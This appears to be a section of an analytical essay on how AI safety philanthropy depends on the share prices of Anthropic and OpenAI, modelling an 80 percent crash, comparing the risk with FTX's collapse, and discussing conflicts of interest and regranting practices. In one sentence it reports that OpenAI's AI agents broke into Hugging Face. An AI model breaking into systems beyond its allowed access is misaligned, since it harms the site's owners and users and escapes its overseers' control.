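In October 2026 Anthropic promised a further 5 percent of its shares to a public benefit fund. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing price, but little of that may go to AI safety groups outside the company. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to continue its safety research in-house and wants the fund to support other kinds of giving. It has mentioned helping with AI's effects on jobs.

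The largest annual figure is a forecast by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this is a modelled projection that assumes both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. The figure covers giving to all causes, not just AI safety.

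| Stage | Money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | Coefficient Giving, 2025 | Over $1 billion | All its causes |
| Granted | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | About $34 million | 86 percent AI |
| Held in shares | Moskovitz and Tuna's former Anthropic stake | Billions, perhaps $12 billion | Not public |
| Held in shares | OpenAI Foundation | About $130 billion | Not only AI safety |
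| Pledged | Anthropic's public benefit fund | $75 billion at the listing price | Mostly other causes |
| Pledged | Anthropic's co-founders | $12 billion per 1 percent of the company | The founders' choice |
| Forecast | New American giving from AI wealth | About $40 billion a year | All causes |

Donors with AI money also have interests of their own. After a popular podcast episode, AI workers gave $40 million to improve the lives of farm animals (Fore 2026, *AI workers just got together and donated $40 million*). That is more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for all causes in 2025. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum discussion from before the listing, thought that careful billionaires would choose charities themselves and that it was wishful thinking for EA members to expect the money to go through their movement.

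AI company shares may also help fund global health work, such as malaria nets. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, nearly three times its reduced allocation for 2022 (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*). If the rise in Anthropic's value helped pay for this, a crash would reduce funding for global health and AI safety at the same time, whereas FTX's failure in 2022 mainly hurt longtermist work.

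### An 80 percent fall

Before a strategy summit in October 2026, Austin Chen, whose organisation Manifund runs a regranting programme, asked roughly five well-informed people how likely a crash in AI companies was. He defined a crash as Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies losing around 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*).

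One respondent, who is generally optimistic about these companies, thought the chance was "not that low". This person had asked Claude, which answered 10 percent, and would have guessed higher if anything. Another respondent suggested having AI systems forecast it properly. Ten percent over two years is about 5 percent a year, the same risk that a worried EA Forum commenter gave in March 2022 that FTX's customers would lose their money. The 10 percent figure is little more than a guess, but it is high enough to plan for.

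Chen suspected that Moskovitz and Tallinn were also heavily exposed to AI, in addition to the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation. Both men were early investors in Anthropic. Nobody has published the share of AI safety funding that depends on AI companies' value, so suppose it is 70 percent. If giving follows the shares' value, an 80 percent fall removes

0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56

or 56 percent of the total. A field that received $100 million a year would receive $44 million, of which $30 million would come from donors without AI shares. If a wider market crash also cost those donors a quarter of their giving, the total would drop to $36.5 million.

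AI safety funding is more concentrated than EA funding was in 2022, by the measure used earlier. If the 70 percent counts as one funder, because it would all fall together, and thirty others give 1 percent each, the effective number of funders is about 2.0. The illustrative figure for 2022 was 2.7, calculated with Open Philanthropy and FTX as independent funders.

A foundation could make its giving follow share prices less closely by basing each year's grants on the average value of its shares over the last three years. After an 80 percent fall, the field's income would then drop by about 19 percent in the first year, 37 percent in the second and 56 percent in the third. Grantees would have time to find other money or close in an orderly way. But the foundation would spend its remaining assets fast. If it normally gives away 5 percent a year, its first year of grants after the crash would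 take about 18 percent of what was left.

If Bass's figures are right, an 80 percent fall from the listing price would still leave the Good Ventures stake worth $2.4 billion, nearly five times its value in early 2025. An organisation that had kept its 2025 budget could probably carry on, but one that had tripled its staff because of the new wealth could not, even though its funder would be richer than when the hiring began.

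### The comparison with FTX

Anthropic's shares are a lawful asset, whereas FTX's apparent wealth rested on its customers' money. This protects grantees from clawbacks when a foundation sells shares and gives away the proceeds. The money comes from whoever bought the shares, so Anthropic's creditors would have no claim to it even if the company later failed. Anthropic's own gifts, such as its matching donations, could still face clawbacks.

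The shares are also much easier to sell than FTT or a stake in FTX. A foundation with $12 billion of Anthropic stock could sell it gradually on a public exchange. This would be harder for Anthropic's benefit fund, whose 5 percent stake is worth almost as much as the company raised in its record listing. Listings also usually come with lock-ups, which bar employees and early investors from selling for some months and leave them as tied to the share price during that time as FTX's founders were.

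Unlike FTX's founders, Moskovitz and Tuna have already given their shares away. This removes the risk that they will change their minds or that their personal creditors will take the shares, but the shares could still fall in price. Anthropic's benefit fund will have less protection, because it will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors could try to claim whatever the fund still had.

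FTX's grantees had nine days between the first damaging news report and the bankruptcy. Shareholders in a listed company see its price every day and its accounts every quarter, and a fall of 80 percent usually takes months. Meta's shares took more than a year to lose about three-quarters of their value in 2021 and 2022. That is long enough to cut a budget if someone is willing to act while the price might still recover.

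The present position is worse in one respect, because many AI safety groups examine AI companies, whereas FTX's grantees were not responsible for examining cryptocurrency exchanges. Stan cites Redwood Research, one of two groups that OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. She writes that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". The companies' critics could therefore lose their income in a crash, and they benefit financially while the companies do well.

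Bass goes further and calls METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, part of Anthropic's payroll. But by his own account the connection is much less direct, since Good Ventures owns the shares and funds other organisations, which fund METR. Moskovitz has also said publicly that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing", which someone trying to protect a share price would be unlikely to say. Several of Coefficient Giving's grantees regularly criticise AI companies. The evidence does not support the claim that Anthropic controls its evaluators.

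Influence is more likely to take the form of people keeping quiet. A commenter on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* worried that people would stop arguing for a halt to AI development because they hoped for donations from AI company staff. Grantmakers might stop recommending such work even to clients with no AI shares, in case clients who do hold them felt they were supporting it indirectly. Such silence would be hard to detect because it leaves no record. Williams argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that the movement as a whole has already grown too close to the companies.

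The same commenter suggested that organisations disclose how much they receive from people who work at leading AI companies or hold much of their wealth in AI shares, and that many organisations cap that amount. The most sensitive organisations would refuse large gifts from such people or seek longer grants that a funder could not easily end. A cap would protect budgets as well as independence. An organisation that took at most a quarter of its income from AI-linked donors would lose at most a fifth of its income in an 80 percent crash, but it would grow more slowly while the money was plentiful.

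### Whether money would matter less if AI stalled

One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might be fine, because "funding is worth much less in that world". If AI companies lose most of their value because progress has stalled, dangerous systems are further away and safety work is less urgent. By contrast, the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, did not reduce the risks its grantees worked on.

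The reply is partly right. By Open Philanthropy's rule of thumb, halving a field's money doubles the value of the next dollar, so cutting the field's income to 44 percent of its previous level makes the next dollar about 2.3 times as valuable if the work remains as important. The next dollar becomes less valuable than before only if the work's importance falls by more than 56 percent.

A complete stall might reduce it that much, though extra years before dangerous AI arrives would also give researchers more time to use the money well. But share prices can collapse while AI keeps improving. Competition could push the price of AI services down to their cost, or investors could decide they had overpaid. Chen imagined the government shutting Anthropic down in favour of a rival's chatbot, which would destroy the donors' wealth and leave the danger intact or make it worse. Olson reports that the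 Trump White House has already criticised EA sharply. A political attack could therefore hit Anthropic and EA charities at once.

Suppose half of all crashes come with a stall that makes safety work a quarter as important, and the other half leave its importance unchanged. On average, the work is then 62.5 percent as important as before, but the next dollar is still worth about 1.4 times as much. The reply is a reason to worry somewhat less about a crash, but not a reason to leave grantees unprepared for one.

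Some Anthropic employees told one of Chen's respondents that an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy. If they are right, donors who swap AI shares for a broad mix of other shares will be less protected than they expect, and will need to hold some cash or government bonds.

### Selling early or holding

Donors who sell AI shares now would still have money if the shares fell and other donors lost theirs. Selling would also reduce their conflict of interest. Holding shares in a single company is risky even when the company looks strong. The finance professor Hendrik Bessembinder studied about 26,000 American stocks going back to 1926 and found that most earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt.

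The arithmetic shows how much optimism it takes to justify holding. Keep the example in which 70 percent of the field's income depends on AI shares. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that they lose 80 percent within two years, and otherwise they gain a fraction x more than safe assets. The field's income is then 44 after a crash and 100 + 70x otherwise. If a dollar's value is proportional to one divided by that income, a donor does better by holding when

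0.9x / (100 + 70x) > (0.1 × 0.8) / 44

This requires a gain of at least 24 percent if there is no crash. A donor who only wanted to maximise the dollars given would need 9 percent. The table shows how the required gain changes with the chance of a crash and the importance of safety work after one.

| Chance of an 80 percent fall | Counting dollars only | Work equally important after a crash | Work half as important after a crash |
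|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 24 percent | 11 percent |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 67 percent | 27 percent |

Even if the market price is fair, AI safety donors should own less Anthropic stock than an ordinary investor would, because as a group they have much more to lose if it falls. The investors who set the price mostly own many other things, so a crash in one company would not ruin them. People who believe in Anthropic may still find a 24 percent gain over two years easy to expect, given how fast its value has grown. When staff could sell in April 2026, so many kept their shares that buyers could not get as many as they wanted, and holding them has been profitable so far.

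The best argument for holding AI shares is that they should be worth most when AI is advancing fastest, when safety work may also be most urgent. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss spending philanthropic money on AI labour during an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. A donor who sold in 2026 might then be able to buy much less of that labour than one who held. But holding does not help an organisation that has to train researchers now, and the argument fails if Anthropic loses to a rival while AI advances rapidly.

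The two cases conflict less than they seem, because a foundation can protect its existing grantees by selling a small part of its holdings. A foundation that gives away 5 percent of its shares' value each year could secure three years of grants by selling 15 percent of them. It would keep most of any future gain from the shares, and the people it funds would not end up in Kettnaker's position. A foundation planning to expand quickly would have to sell more, since its future grants would be larger.

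### Regranting in 2022 and 2026

Older worries about how EA gives money away are also returning now that money is abundant. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* recalls a series of forum posts from spring 2022, when the Future Fund was expanding. One post described online groups that shared ways to game grant applications and people who boasted of pretending to care about a cause to get $10,000. FTX's collapse ended the debate before anyone settled how a community that runs on trust should handle so much money. One commenter proposed that applicants first show useful work on the problem that nobody else had done, which is harder to fake than enthusiasm.

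On 23 November 2026, four days after Anthropic's listing, Nathan Young wrote that EA might be back in a period of "freewheeling regranting much like 2022". In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) asked for examples that could help Lightcone Commons, a new grantmaking effort, do better. He had heard of friends performing for regrantors in their social circle, and of at least one regrantor who favoured people he or she found attractive. These stories are second-hand, and only Young and Chen took part in the discussion, so they are poor evidence of how common such behaviour was or whether it has returned.

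Chen thought the major errors of 2022 were missed opportunities rather than bad grants. He also questioned the Future Fund's decision to keep its regrantors' names private, which was meant to stop people from courting them. He suspected the secrecy had not worked well. Manifund names its regrantors publicly, which makes it easier for applicants to flatter them but also lets outsiders notice when a regrantor funds a friend. Young wanted stricter reporting of conflicts of interest, perhaps with prediction markets on whether a particular evaluator would fail to declare one.

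They also discussed who should handle complaints. CEA's community health team covers EA more than AI safety, so Chen proposed an "AI safety court" that would judge allegations and publish its reasons. Young wanted one or more places to report concerns but did not know how to keep such places from discouraging honest speech.

Young's most serious criticism was that Open Philanthropy should have set money aside to investigate both Bankman-Fried and its own funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, however awkward that would have been. He now wants similar investigations of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and has invited investigative journalists to apply to Lightcone Commons for the money. A journalist with such a grant could examine the other two funders fairly freely, but would depend on Lightcone Commons for the next grant.
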